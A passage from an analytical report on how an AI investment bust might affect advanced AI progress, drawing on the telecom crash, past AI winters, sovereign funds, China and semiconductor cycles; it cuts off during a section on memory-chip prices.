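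The government can also help without paying. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which give a company cash or credit guarantees, and covert ones, which help it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They consider a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November a covert bailout, because it would make data centres and their power supplies easier to build. The bill could limit the delay if local opposition were holding back construction, but it would do much less for companies that had run out of money.

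An overt bailout would face opposition from both parties. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator, writes in *No AI company is too big to fail* that Congress should make clear that taxpayers won't rescue the industry or its investors. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. On the right, Horowitz argues in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that national security doesn't justify unlimited public money for companies that borrowed too much. Politicians have promised no more bailouts before, so this opposition might weaken if a crash threatened jobs and pensions. Even then, they might prefer to help workers and savers directly.

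### Whether Gulf money would outlast a crash

Computer Weekly's *What happens if Silicon Valley's AI investment bubble bursts?* suggests that American labs could turn to authoritarian governments, and describes the Gulf's sovereign funds as "bottomless". The funds hold several trillion dollars between them, but most of that money is already in property, companies and bonds. In a bust, the amount they can invest each year would matter more than their total wealth.

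Governments and sovereign funds are already important investors in AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that the state investor Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded in 2024, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It was also one of the first shareholders in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with SoftBank and Oracle. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns an AI company called Humain.

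Money from the five Gulf funds could be decisive for a single lab. OpenAI still needed $9 billion to complete its latest funding round, and it might need another $120 billion by the end of 2030. That is nearly $30 billion a year, or about a third of what the funds invested in 2024. They could provide that much, but only by giving up many other investments to back one very risky company.

The behavior of sovereign funds in an earlier technology boom gives some reason to doubt that they would pay instead. In 2017 the Saudi fund and Mubadala promised $60 billion to SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which invested in start-ups. After the Vision Fund lost heavily on companies such as WeWork, neither of them joined the second fund, and SoftBank had to finance it alone.

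How much the funds can invest depends on both oil prices and technology share prices, which don't always move together. In 2022 technology shares fell and the Saudi fund reported a loss of more than $10 billion, but high oil prices brought the state oil company, Aramco, a record profit of $161 billion. Saudi Arabia therefore had new money to invest when other investors were retreating. But in 2008 oil fell from above $140 a barrel to below $40 in less than six months as share prices collapsed.

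The funds would therefore be a better backstop in a crash confined to technology than in one that caused a worldwide recession. The war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, makes their position harder to judge because it has pushed up fuel prices but can also stop Gulf exporters from shipping their oil.

Some Gulf money also goes into data centres at home, such as a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. These data centres need American permission to import the best chips. On 20 November Trump threatened large penalties for companies that built data centres abroad, but Bessent said two days later that the penalties applied to American companies, not to Gulf allies' projects.

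### Whether a bust would favour China

China's government has more ways to keep AI investment going. Its third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) from the finance ministry, large state banks and other public investors. A separate AI fund has 60 billion yuan. In 2025 Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years, or about $27 billion a year. Local governments give companies vouchers to rent computing power, and some subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips.

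Chatham House argues that this mixture of state and private money would protect China if American investors lost interest. American companies would raise prices and concentrate on rich customers and defence. Chinese companies would then sell cheap, open models to the rest of the world, especially developing countries, and their systems would become the standard because switching is expensive. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, also thinks China is less exposed, because its policy aims to put AI to work in factories, logistics and public services rather than to build frontier models for their own sake.

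This account is plausible about who would win customers but much weaker about who would build advanced AI, because Lee describes China's advantage as coming from caring less about the frontier. Chinese labs have also been able to learn from American models, and would have less to learn if American progress slowed.

Later events have contradicted part of the argument. Chatham House thought in December 2025 that language models were reaching a plateau, but time horizons grew faster in 2026. American companies haven't retreated to expensive products either, since prices fell sharply in November.

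Chinese labs depend partly on the stock market. If Chinese AI shares fell with American ones, loss-making labs like Zhipu would find it harder to sell new shares, and the state would have to decide which of them to save.

China's local governments may not be able to help much. Their income from selling land fell by more than 40% between 2021 and 2024. They have also wasted some of what they spent on AI. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of the country's new computing capacity was idle, partly because inexperienced investors had built data centres in the wrong places or with the wrong equipment.

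American export controls probably make advanced chips, rather than money, the tightest limit on China's AI development. An American bust could loosen that limit, since Nvidia would have chips to spare and a stronger reason to lobby for permission to sell them there. But Chatham House thinks the US might respond with stricter controls to protect its lead.

### Too big to fail, and for whom

A company is too big to fail if letting it collapse would do much more damage than rescuing it. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, used roughly this definition in 2010 to explain the bank rescues, as Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026) notes. Nvidia fits the definition better than any lab, because it made up 8% of the S&P 500 in October and has guaranteed other companies' debts.

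Nvidia's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion the day Trump pressed its board to reinstate Jensen Huang. Critics such as the former labour secretary Robert Reich thought the government had already rescued the company, but the intervention used no public money and produced no chips. It is evidence that Trump will act quickly to support share prices, but not that he would pay for training runs.

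The risk that China would overtake the US if American labs failed gives the government a good reason to keep at least one strong lab, but much less reason to pay for every lab to keep growing. Google would probably provide that strong lab in most busts. A lead is relative, so if a bust slowed both countries, American labs could stay ahead while doing less research. Export controls also protect a lead at little cost to the budget.

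A rescue could also protect creditors without preserving AI research. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, told the Bulletin that the Federal Reserve would probably respond to a crash by injecting huge amounts of cash into the financial system. When the Fed rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, banks that had bought protection from AIG recovered what they were owed. A similar rescue might repay a data centre's lenders but leave the building empty.

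Help for workers might not protect investment either. In 2020 Congress gave airlines money on condition that they spent it on wages. Delta Air Lines took the money but still cut capital expenditure from $4.9 billion in 2019 to $1.9 billion in 2020, because it had few passengers and little need for new aircraft. A lab with similar support could keep its staff but cancel its next big training run.

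A draft resolution by senior House Democrats would deny new funds to AI companies and lenders facing collapse and would support "all harmed Americans instead", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*.

### Whether public money could arrive in time

Congress can act within weeks in an emergency. President Bush signed the $700 billion bank rescue on 3 October 2008, 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, even though the House had voted down an earlier version. Industrial programmes take longer. The CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, became law in August 2022, but the government didn't finalise Intel's award until November 2024. Most of that money was still unpaid nine months later, when the government converted it into Intel shares.

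OpenAI might run out of money in one to three years. An emergency law could provide funds before then, but a programme like the CHIPS Act might take too long. The regular budget would be slower than an emergency law but faster than such a programme, because money that the president requests in early 2027 would normally become available that October at the earliest. If the government spent the money on new data centres, researchers would wait another year or more for the compute. Paying a lab's rent on existing chips would help immediately, but it would also look most like the bailout that critics in both parties oppose.

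Congress moved quickly in 2008 because banks were failing within days. A lab that cancels experiments and postpones training runs to save money may never create that kind of emergency, so its research could shrink for a year or more before anyone in Washington had to decide whether to rescue the lab.

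## What the dot-com and telecom crashes did to internet technology

The US government did not rescue the internet and telecom companies that failed between 2000 and 2002, but internet use still grew every year. Croucher treats this as a precedent for AI, because people eventually used the networks built in the 1990s even though many of the companies that built them failed. But advanced AI depends on the technology improving, and fibre-optic transmission equipment seems to have improved more slowly after the crash.

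### Internet shares first, then the carriers

The Nasdaq Composite lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Venture capital investment in American start-ups fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. Online shops with heavy losses failed early. Pets.com closed in November 2000, and the grocery service Webvan went bankrupt in July 2001.

These start-ups had been spending investors' money on internet connections, so when they failed, the carriers that ran the networks lost customers. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the carriers' boom to 1997 and attributes it to changes in technology and regulation. A 1996 law had opened local American telephone markets to new companies, and engineers had learned to send many colours of light through one fibre at once, each carrying its own data. These changes made the market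 very hard to forecast, and the forecasts turned out to be badly wrong.

The most damaging mistake was overestimating how fast internet traffic was growing. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko collected examples in a 2002 talk, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. He quotes an executive at UUNET, a large internet carrier, who claimed in September 2000 that usage had doubled every three months for five years, which would be a millionfold increase. Odlyzko estimated that traffic roughly doubled each year from 1997, a pace that produces a 32-fold increase in five years.

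Investors also applied the imagined growth to the whole long-distance network, although the internet used only about 10% of its bandwidth in 1997. Private data lines used 45% and grew about 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and grew about 10% a year. If internet traffic doubled annually, total demand would have grown only fourfold in four years, which matches the growth Odlyzko reports for 1997 to 2001. Over the same period, potential capacity grew about 500-fold, because carriers laid enough cable to increase the length of long-distance fibre fivefold and better equipment raised the amount each fibre could carry about 100-fold.

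According to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), the crash came when investors realised that capacity greatly exceeded traffic. Winstar, worth more than $4.4 billion at its peak in 2000, failed in April 2001. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, followed in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. The European carrier KPNQwest collapsed that spring, and in July UUNET's owner, WorldCom, filed what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Some carriers had inflated their reported sales by swapping capacity with one another, which hid how few outside customers they had.

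The telecom industry ran up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide and its shares lost $4 trillion of value, according to Noam (2006). Carriers halved their capital investment, and conditions did not stabilise until 2004. Shares in the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lost about 99% of their value. Other technology spending recovered sooner. American business investment in computers, software and communications equipment fell nearly 17% in 2001, but in 2003 it grew 21% after adjusting for price changes, only slightly slower than before the crash.

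In 2000, American business investment peaked three quarters after share prices did. Econbrowser's *Imagine* (2026) applied that lag to the AI boom in July 2026. If investment peaked three quarters after the Nasdaq's October 2026 record, it would peak in the summer of 2027, so the continued spending in December 2026 would be expected even at the start of a bust. But Econbrowser also considers the comparison with 2000 weak, because most of the big technology firms had been able to pay for their investment out of past profits.

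### Use of the internet kept growing

The table shows Odlyzko's estimates of traffic on the main American networks, the number of high-speed lines, and the price of internet transit. The line counts come from the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecom regulator, which then defined high-speed as faster than 200 kilobits a second in at least one direction. The transit price is what a network paid a carrier each month for one megabit a second of access to the rest of the internet, according to the industry analyst William Norton.

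| Year | US backbone traffic in December, terabytes | US high-speed lines at year-end | Transit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 2.8 million | $800 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 7.1 million | $675 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 12.8 million | $400 |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 19.9 million | $200 |

Internet traffic kept growing through the crash, though estimates of the pace differ. *Internet Traffic Growth*, a paper Odlyzko published in 2003, found that traffic was still close to doubling each year. Lawrence Roberts, one of the engineers who designed the internet's forerunner, thought traffic across the core networks was quadrupling each year, according to a page at Columbia University.

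Growth did slow eventually. Odlyzko's later figures imply that American backbone traffic rose about 54% a year from 2002 to 2006. Growth in the number of computers on the internet also slowed during the crash, from 66% in the year to January 2000 to 29% in the year to July 2002, according to another Columbia University page. It is hard to know how much of this slowdown the crash caused, because a technology usually grows more slowly once many people have it.

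Broadband spread even though several providers failed. Excite@Home, which provided internet service to about four million cable customers, went bankrupt in 2001. Cable companies moved most of these customers to their own networks, since the customers paid every month and their homes were already wired. Americans added more high-speed lines in 2002 than in 2000.

The crash also made bandwidth cheaper. By Norton's figures, the transit price fell about 25% a year from 1998 to 2000 and about 44% a year from 2000 to 2003, when it reached $120. By 2010 it was about $5. Odlyzko calculated at the end of 2002 that carrying all American backbone traffic would cost only about $2 billion a year at the prices of the time, while customers other than households spent about $15 billion on internet connections. Most of the cost was in the local links, so the price of long-distance transport was already a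 minor obstacle to new services.

### Who ended up with the fibre

Bankruptcy usually changed who owned a network without shutting it down. In 2003, Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had listed assets of $22.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy. The American carrier Level 3 later bought the whole company and added the cables to its own network. The satellite-phone company Iridium, which failed in 1999, is a more extreme case. According to Caslon, investors had put about $6 billion into it, and new owners bought it for $25 million. The new owners kept the satellites running for nearly two decades.

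The new owners could charge low prices because they didn't have to earn back what the builders had spent. Much of the fibre was also "dark", meaning it had no equipment at the ends to send light through it. A buyer could acquire a strand without digging a trench, then add equipment when needed. American universities used dark fibre to build a national research network from 2003, and Google began acquiring some around 2005. YouTube started that year, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. Both needed enormous amounts of bandwidth, which would have cost far more at 1999 prices.

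Demand took roughly a decade to catch up with the capacity built during the boom. If potential capacity had grown 500-fold and demand fourfold, demand had to rise another 125-fold to restore the 1997 balance between them. At the growth rates Odlyzko gives for internet traffic, private lines and voice, that would take about eight years from the end of 2001. If internet traffic instead grew 54% a year from 2002, it would take about twelve. The calculation ignores fibre laid after 2001 and assumes that every older strand could use the best equipment available that year.

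Engineers' accounts fit this range. Tkach, a Bell Labs researcher, wrote in *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond* (2010) that systems from the start of the decade were "becoming full now". Richardson and colleagues warned in *Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres* (2013) that some carriers with few spare fibres would have to install expensive new cables.

### Whether better equipment arrived late

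Growth in the capacity of a single fibre seems to have slowed. Winzer, an optical engineer at Bell Labs, writes in a review of the field's history that commercial systems doubled their capacity every year for about five years during the boom. Essiambre and Tkach report in *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (2012) that capacity had grown 10,000-fold over three decades but only tenfold in the last one.

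At the average pace of the first two decades, a tenfold improvement took a little under seven years. After the boom it took ten years, so by about 2010 the technology was roughly three years behind its earlier trend. Individual products also improved more slowly. *Growth in the "New Economy"* describes a system due to ship in 2000 that could send 560 gigabits a second through one fibre. By 2013 carriers were installing systems that could eventually send about 20,000 gigabits a second, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (2015). That is an improvement of about 32% a year, compared with annual doubling in the late 1990s.

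The optics society Optica gives a much higher estimate of the long-run trend, an average increase of about 100-fold every ten years for thirty years, or a millionfold in total. This estimate can't describe the same systems as the 10,000-fold figure, and it may include laboratory records that took years to become products. It also doesn't show whether the pace changed after 2000.

Faster network standards also took longer to arrive. Ethernet, the most common standard for connecting computers and routers, reached 1 gigabit a second in 1998 and 10 gigabits in 2002. The group that wrote the 100-gigabit version didn't begin until 2006, and the standard came out in 2010. During the bust, the trade magazine Lightwave reported that a new cycle of fibre buying would probably begin in 2003 or 2004, along with 40-gigabit networks. AT&T, one of the largest American carriers, finished upgrading its backbone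 to 40 gigabits in 2008.

Lower research spending is an obvious possible explanation. Noam writes that telecom R&D "withered", and Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, cut its R&D spending from about $3.5 billion in its 2001 financial year to $1.5 billion in 2003. Cisco's research budget also took years to recover. Tkach says that interest and investment in long-distance optics had diminished since the collapse, and *Capacity Demand and Technology Challenges for Lightwave Systems* (2006) argued that basic research "must be urgently revived". Both sources are by optical researchers, who had an interest in more funding for their field, but Lucent's accounts support the claim that investment fell.

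But the cuts probably explain only part of the slowdown. Tkach attributes the loss of interest largely to the enormous capacity carriers already had. At the end of 2002, one fibre with the best equipment could carry 800 gigabits a second, while all the traffic on American backbones averaged about 300. Few carriers would have paid for a better system then, even if Lucent had kept every researcher.

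Physics also made further progress harder. The rapid gains of the 1990s had come largely from adding more colours of light, but the amplifiers along a cable can handle only a limited range of them. Beyond that, engineers had to fit more data into each colour, and noise and distortion limit how far this can go. Optics & Photonics News reports that the data rate of a single colour rose steadily by about 20% a year, so the crash had no clear effect on it. Research also continued. By 2007 Bell Labs was testing a 100-gigabit link on Verizon's network in Florida, according to IEEE ComSoc's *2016 OCP Summit* (2016).

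Three years is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how long the crash delayed fibre technology. The delay did little harm to internet users at the time because services could grow using capacity that was already installed. Carriers could also lay more cable once the existing cables began to fill. Winzer reports that the world's stock of installed fibre grew about 15% a year after 2000, half as fast as before but enough to reach more than three billion kilometres.

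### Chips are a poor substitute for fibre

AI chips don't last long enough to sit unused until demand grows, as fibre did. Winzer notes that operators had taken almost no installed fibre out of service since the 1970s. TAT-14, a transatlantic cable that opened in March 2001, carried traffic until December 2020. The large cloud companies assume in their accounts that their servers last five or six years. Some chips last longer, as the strong market for Nvidia's A100 in October 2026 showed, but a chip that sat unused until its ninth year would have little value.

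Fibre can also be upgraded with new equipment at its ends, so a cable from 2001 could carry far more data in 2015 than its builders had planned. An AI chip can run better software, but its speed and memory are fixed when it leaves the factory. AI chips are therefore more like the equipment that carriers attached to the fibre. Odlyzko thought the glut of that equipment was less severe than the glut of fibre, partly because the equipment went out of date quickly. For the same reason, an AI chip glut would end sooner than the fibre glut did, but it would leave less for later users.

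An AI glut would also probably start out much smaller than the fibre glut. If half of all AI chips stood idle and the use of compute doubled every year, customers would need them all within a year. Even old AI chips still had customers in autumn 2026, unlike dark fibre, though November's overhang of unsold servers shows that this can change. Even if the overhang grows, chipmakers should have to wait much less than a decade for new orders, which makes a very long delay to AI less likely.

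High use today doesn't guarantee that customers will pay enough later, since AI labs buy much of their compute with investors' money, as the dot-com start-ups did with bandwidth. Ordinary businesses have adopted AI quickly by historical standards. *Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun, 2025) cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of American businesses using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to nearly 10% two years later. Odlyzko argued that new technologies take about a decade to spread widely, even on the internet. If AI is similar, spending that doubles in a single year could still grow much faster than adoption.

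The largest difference is how long spare capacity could support growth. Internet traffic could double every year on fibre that carriers had already laid, and a new video site needed no breakthrough in optics. Frontier AI has needed more compute each year, so cheap chips from a glut would sustain a lab's previous growth in compute for only a few months. A 125-fold surplus like the one in fibre would last about three and a half years at 4x growth a year, but nobody has built a comparable surplus of AI chips. A halt in purchases would therefore slow frontier AI much sooner than it slowed the internet, unless better algorithms made up for the missing compute.

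AI companies also cannot separate serving customers from doing research as easily as the telecom industry did. Cable companies could connect more homes while Lucent was cutting its laboratories, because connecting homes and running laboratories used different people and equipment. AI labs serve customers and run experiments on the same chips, so growing use after a bust could slow research.

The companies that pay for AI are financially stronger than the carriers were. Most of the carriers had little income apart from their networks, whereas Google and Microsoft have large profits from advertising and software. Those profits might fall if the bust caused a recession, which is a real possibility because AI investment is so large. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. It also reports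 that this contribution exceeded that of the dot-com boom, which ended in a crash that led to only a mild American recession.

Data-centre buildings and their grid connections are more like fibre than chips are, because they last for decades and can serve several generations of chips. If a bankrupt neocloud left behind a building with power, a new owner could fill it with chips much faster than it could build a new site. Such sites would shorten the recovery after a bust if their first owners had finished them before running out of money.

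## What earlier funding collapses did to AI research

AI research lost much of its funding twice, in the 1970s and again after 1987, in periods known as AI winters. Research continued through both, and some of the methods behind today's models date from them, though a few kinds of work were set back about a decade. But during those periods, AI researchers used computers that other industries paid to improve. Frontier labs today have much less of that protection.

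### The first collapse

Early AI research depended on very few funders. In the United States, most of the money came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from supporting basic research unless it had "direct and apparent" use for a specific military function. DARPA began to demand interim reports and practical results.

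The clearest American cut was in speech recognition. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to building a system that could understand continuous speech, and planned to fund a second five years. The target was a vocabulary of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest and may have exceeded the target. But DARPA hadn't fully settled the rules of the test in advance, some of its managers thought the project had failed, and it never funded the second five years.

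In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. The council cut its AI funding, and British AI took ten years to recover, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999). The recovery came with the Alvey programme of 1983, which had about £350 million from government and industry. In the meantime, Britain lost researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who earned his doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in 1978 and moved to the United States after struggling to find funding at home. He later led the revival of neural networks.

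Lighthill's report also influenced DARPA, which moved money out of robotics. This hurt SRI, a Californian institute that had built the robot Shakey. One of its researchers, Peter Hart, switched to working on a program that advised geologists on where to find minerals, which became well known in the next AI boom.

The historian Thomas Haigh thinks the first AI winter is largely a myth. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, he reports that membership in the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, supposedly the winter's worst years. He also argues that Lighthill's assignment was to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh, and he doubts that the resulting report caused an international collapse.

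Membership is a better measure of interest than of research, since joining a society is easy. Haigh accepts that the most famous laboratories may have suffered, but the evidence on them is mixed. Phillips writes that DARPA's AI funding began to fall in the late 1970s, while the National Research Council found that DARPA's payments to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell as the agency's demands grew. The first winter was probably severe for British AI, American robotics and speech recognition, and mild for much of the rest of the field.

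### The second collapse

The boom of the 1980s was about expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to a specialist's job. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. Companies spent even more. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone, when the federal government spent $157 million on AI research.

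The first market to fail was for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the programming language that most AI researchers used. Phillips puts this market at $200 million in 1986, and Symbolics held 58% of it. In May 1986 Symbolics had 880 employees and its half-year revenue had risen 73%, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Eleven months later its rival Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues report in *Symbolics, Inc* that the company's product sales fell from $101.6 million in its 1986 financial year to $55.6 million in 1988. Its income from training and consulting doubled to $25.5 million, but this was not enough to save it.

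Lisp machines failed largely because Sun and other companies began selling general-purpose workstations that ran AI programs at far lower cost. Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, lost business, but AI researchers could buy more computing power with the same grant.

Expert systems themselves declined more slowly. The computer maker DEC said two of them saved it more than $40 million a year. But Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems, and few other companies could afford that. The four leading expert-system firms all lasted at least another decade before they were bought or closed. In the late 1990s the North American market was still worth about $250 million a year.

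Public money did not fall immediately either. Total federal funding for AI rose from $257 million in 1987 to $274 million in 1988, although DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million. DARPA abandoned its project to build a self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987, and it later redirected computer research towards fast numerical calculation. The budget that included DARPA's basic AI research then shrank from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

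Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had frightened American and European governments into spending more on AI, ended in 1992. It cost more than 50 billion yen (about $400 million) and missed its most ambitious goals, but ran for roughly as long as planned.

Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms*. He considers this second AI winter real and describes it as a two-decade slump, at least in the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding and publications kept rising.

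### What researchers achieved anyway

The table lists some important results from the winters and the boom between them.

| Result | Date | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN, an expert system that helped doctors diagnose blood infections | 1972–1980 | American health agencies |
| Statistical speech recognition | 1970s and 1980s | IBM, later DARPA as well |
| A widely read demonstration of backpropagation, which trains networks with several layers | 1986 | The US Navy and a private foundation |
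| Bayesian networks, a way to reason with uncertain evidence | 1988 | Mostly public research grants |
| Convolutional networks that read handwritten digits | 1989–1996 | The telephone company AT&T |
| Long short-term memory, a network that remembers earlier parts of a sequence | 1997 | Germany's public research foundation |

Backpropagation appeared in the middle of the expert-systems boom, when neural networks were getting little of the funding. Yet neural networks became the basis of modern AI, not the far better-funded rule-based systems of the 1980s. A large research budget therefore doesn't guarantee progress if most of it goes to the wrong method.

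Much of this work continued under other names. IBM's speech group didn't think of its research as AI. Neural-network researchers preferred "machine learning", and companies that still used rules to automate decisions called the rules "business logic". Research therefore declined less than conference attendance and the popularity of the term "artificial intelligence" did. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although the National Research Council attributes part of the increase to changes in what the patent office would accept.

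### How much time the winters cost

A gap in funding is usually longer than the delay it causes, because someone else may continue the work. DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984, about eight years after its first programme ended. But IBM continued to work on speech recognition and hired James and Janet Baker, Carnegie Mellon researchers who had been part of the DARPA programme, so the delay was probably much shorter than eight years.

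Work on self-driving vehicles also continued after DARPA dropped its project. Carnegie Mellon kept developing its own vehicles, and in 1995 one of them steered itself for about 98% of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego. DARPA's next big push came in 2004, when it held a race for driverless vehicles.

Machine translation probably lost more time. American funding dried up after a critical government report in 1966, before either AI winter, and IBM didn't introduce its statistical approach until the late 1980s. Even then, researchers in Canada and Europe kept working during the gap of about twenty years.

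Neural networks are the most important case for AI today. They lost support after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of single-layer networks. Paul Werbos described a way to train multilayer networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but the method attracted little attention until 1986. The twelve-year delay might have been shorter if more people had been working on neural networks, but the main obstacle was that leading AI researchers had lost interest in them, which could also have happened in a boom.

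After 1986, a lack of data and computing power probably limited AI research more than a lack of grants did. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network trained on more than a million labelled pictures from the internet. They used two video-game graphics cards, which together cost about $1,000. In theory, these cards could do more calculations per second than the world's fastest supercomputer in 1997, which had cost about $50 million. No plausible research grant in the 1990s would have given a small university group that much computing power.

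This argument may still understate the harm the winters did, because abandoned research is harder to find afterwards than successful research. Some students who would have made important discoveries presumably chose another field. Haigh notes that grants became harder to get after 1987, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students and new researchers. Waltz, in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that technologies such as speech recognition and fraud detection would not exist without three decades of sustained federal support. If he is right, a complete loss of public money would have badly harmed the field, but his description of the support as "sustained" also suggests that the winters never came close to a complete loss.

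### Computers that AI did not pay for

Computers improved quickly through both winters because AI was a tiny part of the market. Customers spent $200 million on Lisp machines in 1986, less than 0.5% of IBM's revenue that year. Banks, offices, engineers and later video-game players paid for better chips, and AI researchers benefited without contributing much. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about neural networks, which needed the cheap computers that had displaced expert systems.

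Speech recognition shows how large this benefit was. In the late 1970s the Bakers' program at IBM needed about an hour of mainframe time to recognise one sentence from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. If the sentence took five seconds to say, the program was 720 times too slow for conversation. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would close that gap in about 19 years. In 1997 the Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, released a program that transcribed continuous speech on a personal computer. It had a vocabulary of 23,000 words and ran on a much cheaper machine, so better methods must have helped too.

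AI companies are now among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a bust could reduce the money for developing better ones. Even if it didn't, improvements in chips alone would no longer sustain the recent pace of AI. Suppose a lab's budget stays flat and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. The lab's compute then grows by about 41% a year. If 4x a year is normal, the earlier model gives

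f = ln 1.41 / ln 4 ≈ 0.25

so progress would run at a quarter of its normal speed. A two-year winter of this kind would delay AI by 1.5 years, and a ten-year winter by 7.5 years. Researchers in the 1990s lost less in a winter because their budgets had never grown anything like fast enough to quadruple their compute every year.

### Whether a third winter could happen

Haigh gives three main reasons why early AI was so vulnerable to the decisions of a few funding agencies. Research was concentrated in a handful of laboratories, it needed expensive computers, and it had led to few products that anyone would buy. The first two are true again. A few companies do most frontier research, and a few cloud companies own most of the machines. The third no longer applies, since OpenAI alone has annualized revenue of about $50 billion.

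Steve Hall, the chief AI officer of the research firm ISG, told Fortune (2025) that another AI winter was a remote possibility. Senator also points out that specialised AI hardware used to be made in small quantities, mainly for research labs, whereas some of the world's richest companies now make it. Nvidia is unlikely to disappear as Symbolics did, but it could sell fewer chips or spend less on designing new ones.

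Paying customers make it unlikely that AI research will nearly stop, but they don't guarantee that it will keep growing. Expert systems also had paying customers, some of whom saved a lot of money. Their business supported a small industry for years after the crash, but not the investment that people had expected in 1985. If today's customers paid only for the models they already had, AI companies could survive while spending much less on research.

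How much a bust delays advanced AI also depends on what the necessary research costs. The most valuable work of the AI winters was often cheap. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer at Microsoft and within months matched a speech system that the company had developed for more than a decade. A university could afford similar work after a bust, but not a frontier training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

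A bust might even help research on new methods. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in the dominant approach after 1987 made room for other ideas. Large language models are now similarly dominant. Senator counted papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title at a leading AI conference and found 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. If these models can't lead to advanced AI, a bust that moved some of their researchers to other approaches could help advanced AI arrive sooner.

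## What chip industry slumps did to chip technology

Chips kept improving through the AI winters even though the chip industry slumped repeatedly. In four of the worst slumps since 1985, new generations of chips arrived at about the time the leading companies had planned. The slumps did much more damage to the supply of factories that could make these chips. This damage matters more now because AI companies need huge numbers of advanced chips as well as better ones.

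### Why chip sales swing

A large chip plant takes roughly two to three years to build and equip. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) notes that little can therefore be done to increase supply in the short term. A plant ordered in a boom may open in a slump, and a company that cancels one in a slump may be short of chips in the next boom.

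Hutcheson (2026), in *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry*, counts 14 downturns since 1963, with an average fall of 8% for chips and 20% for the equipment that makes them. He attributes the downturns to the long wait for new capacity, combined with sudden changes in demand. He finds little correlation between downturns and overspending in the preceding boom, which people often blame.

Equipment sales fall further than chip sales because they depend on how fast chip demand is growing. Suppose a company can process 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made from) a month, and replaces equipment for 5,000 of them each year. If demand grows 20% a year, it buys equipment for 25,000 wafers. If growth slows to 10%, it needs equipment for only 15,000, which is 40% less. If demand stops growing, it needs equipment for only 5,000, which is 80% less than at 20% growth, even though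 it sells as many chips as before. So AI companies could cause a slump in plant building just by keeping their chip purchases level.

### A memory-price cycle, 2021 to 2026

Memory has the sharpest cycles because standard memory chips differ little between companies, so buyers choose mostly on price. In the summer of 2021, after a pandemic rush to buy computers, a common PC memory chip cost about $4.10. Memory makers were earning well and invested more. The American company Micron raised its capital expenditure to about $12 billion in its 2022 financial year.

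By then people were buying fewer PCs and phones. Computer makers used up the memory they had in stock instead of ordering more, while memory makers' recent investments were still adding to supply. An idle plant costs nearly as much as a busy one, so the memory makers kept producing. By September 2023 the same chip cost about $1.30, and Micron's yearly revenue had halved to $15.5 billion.

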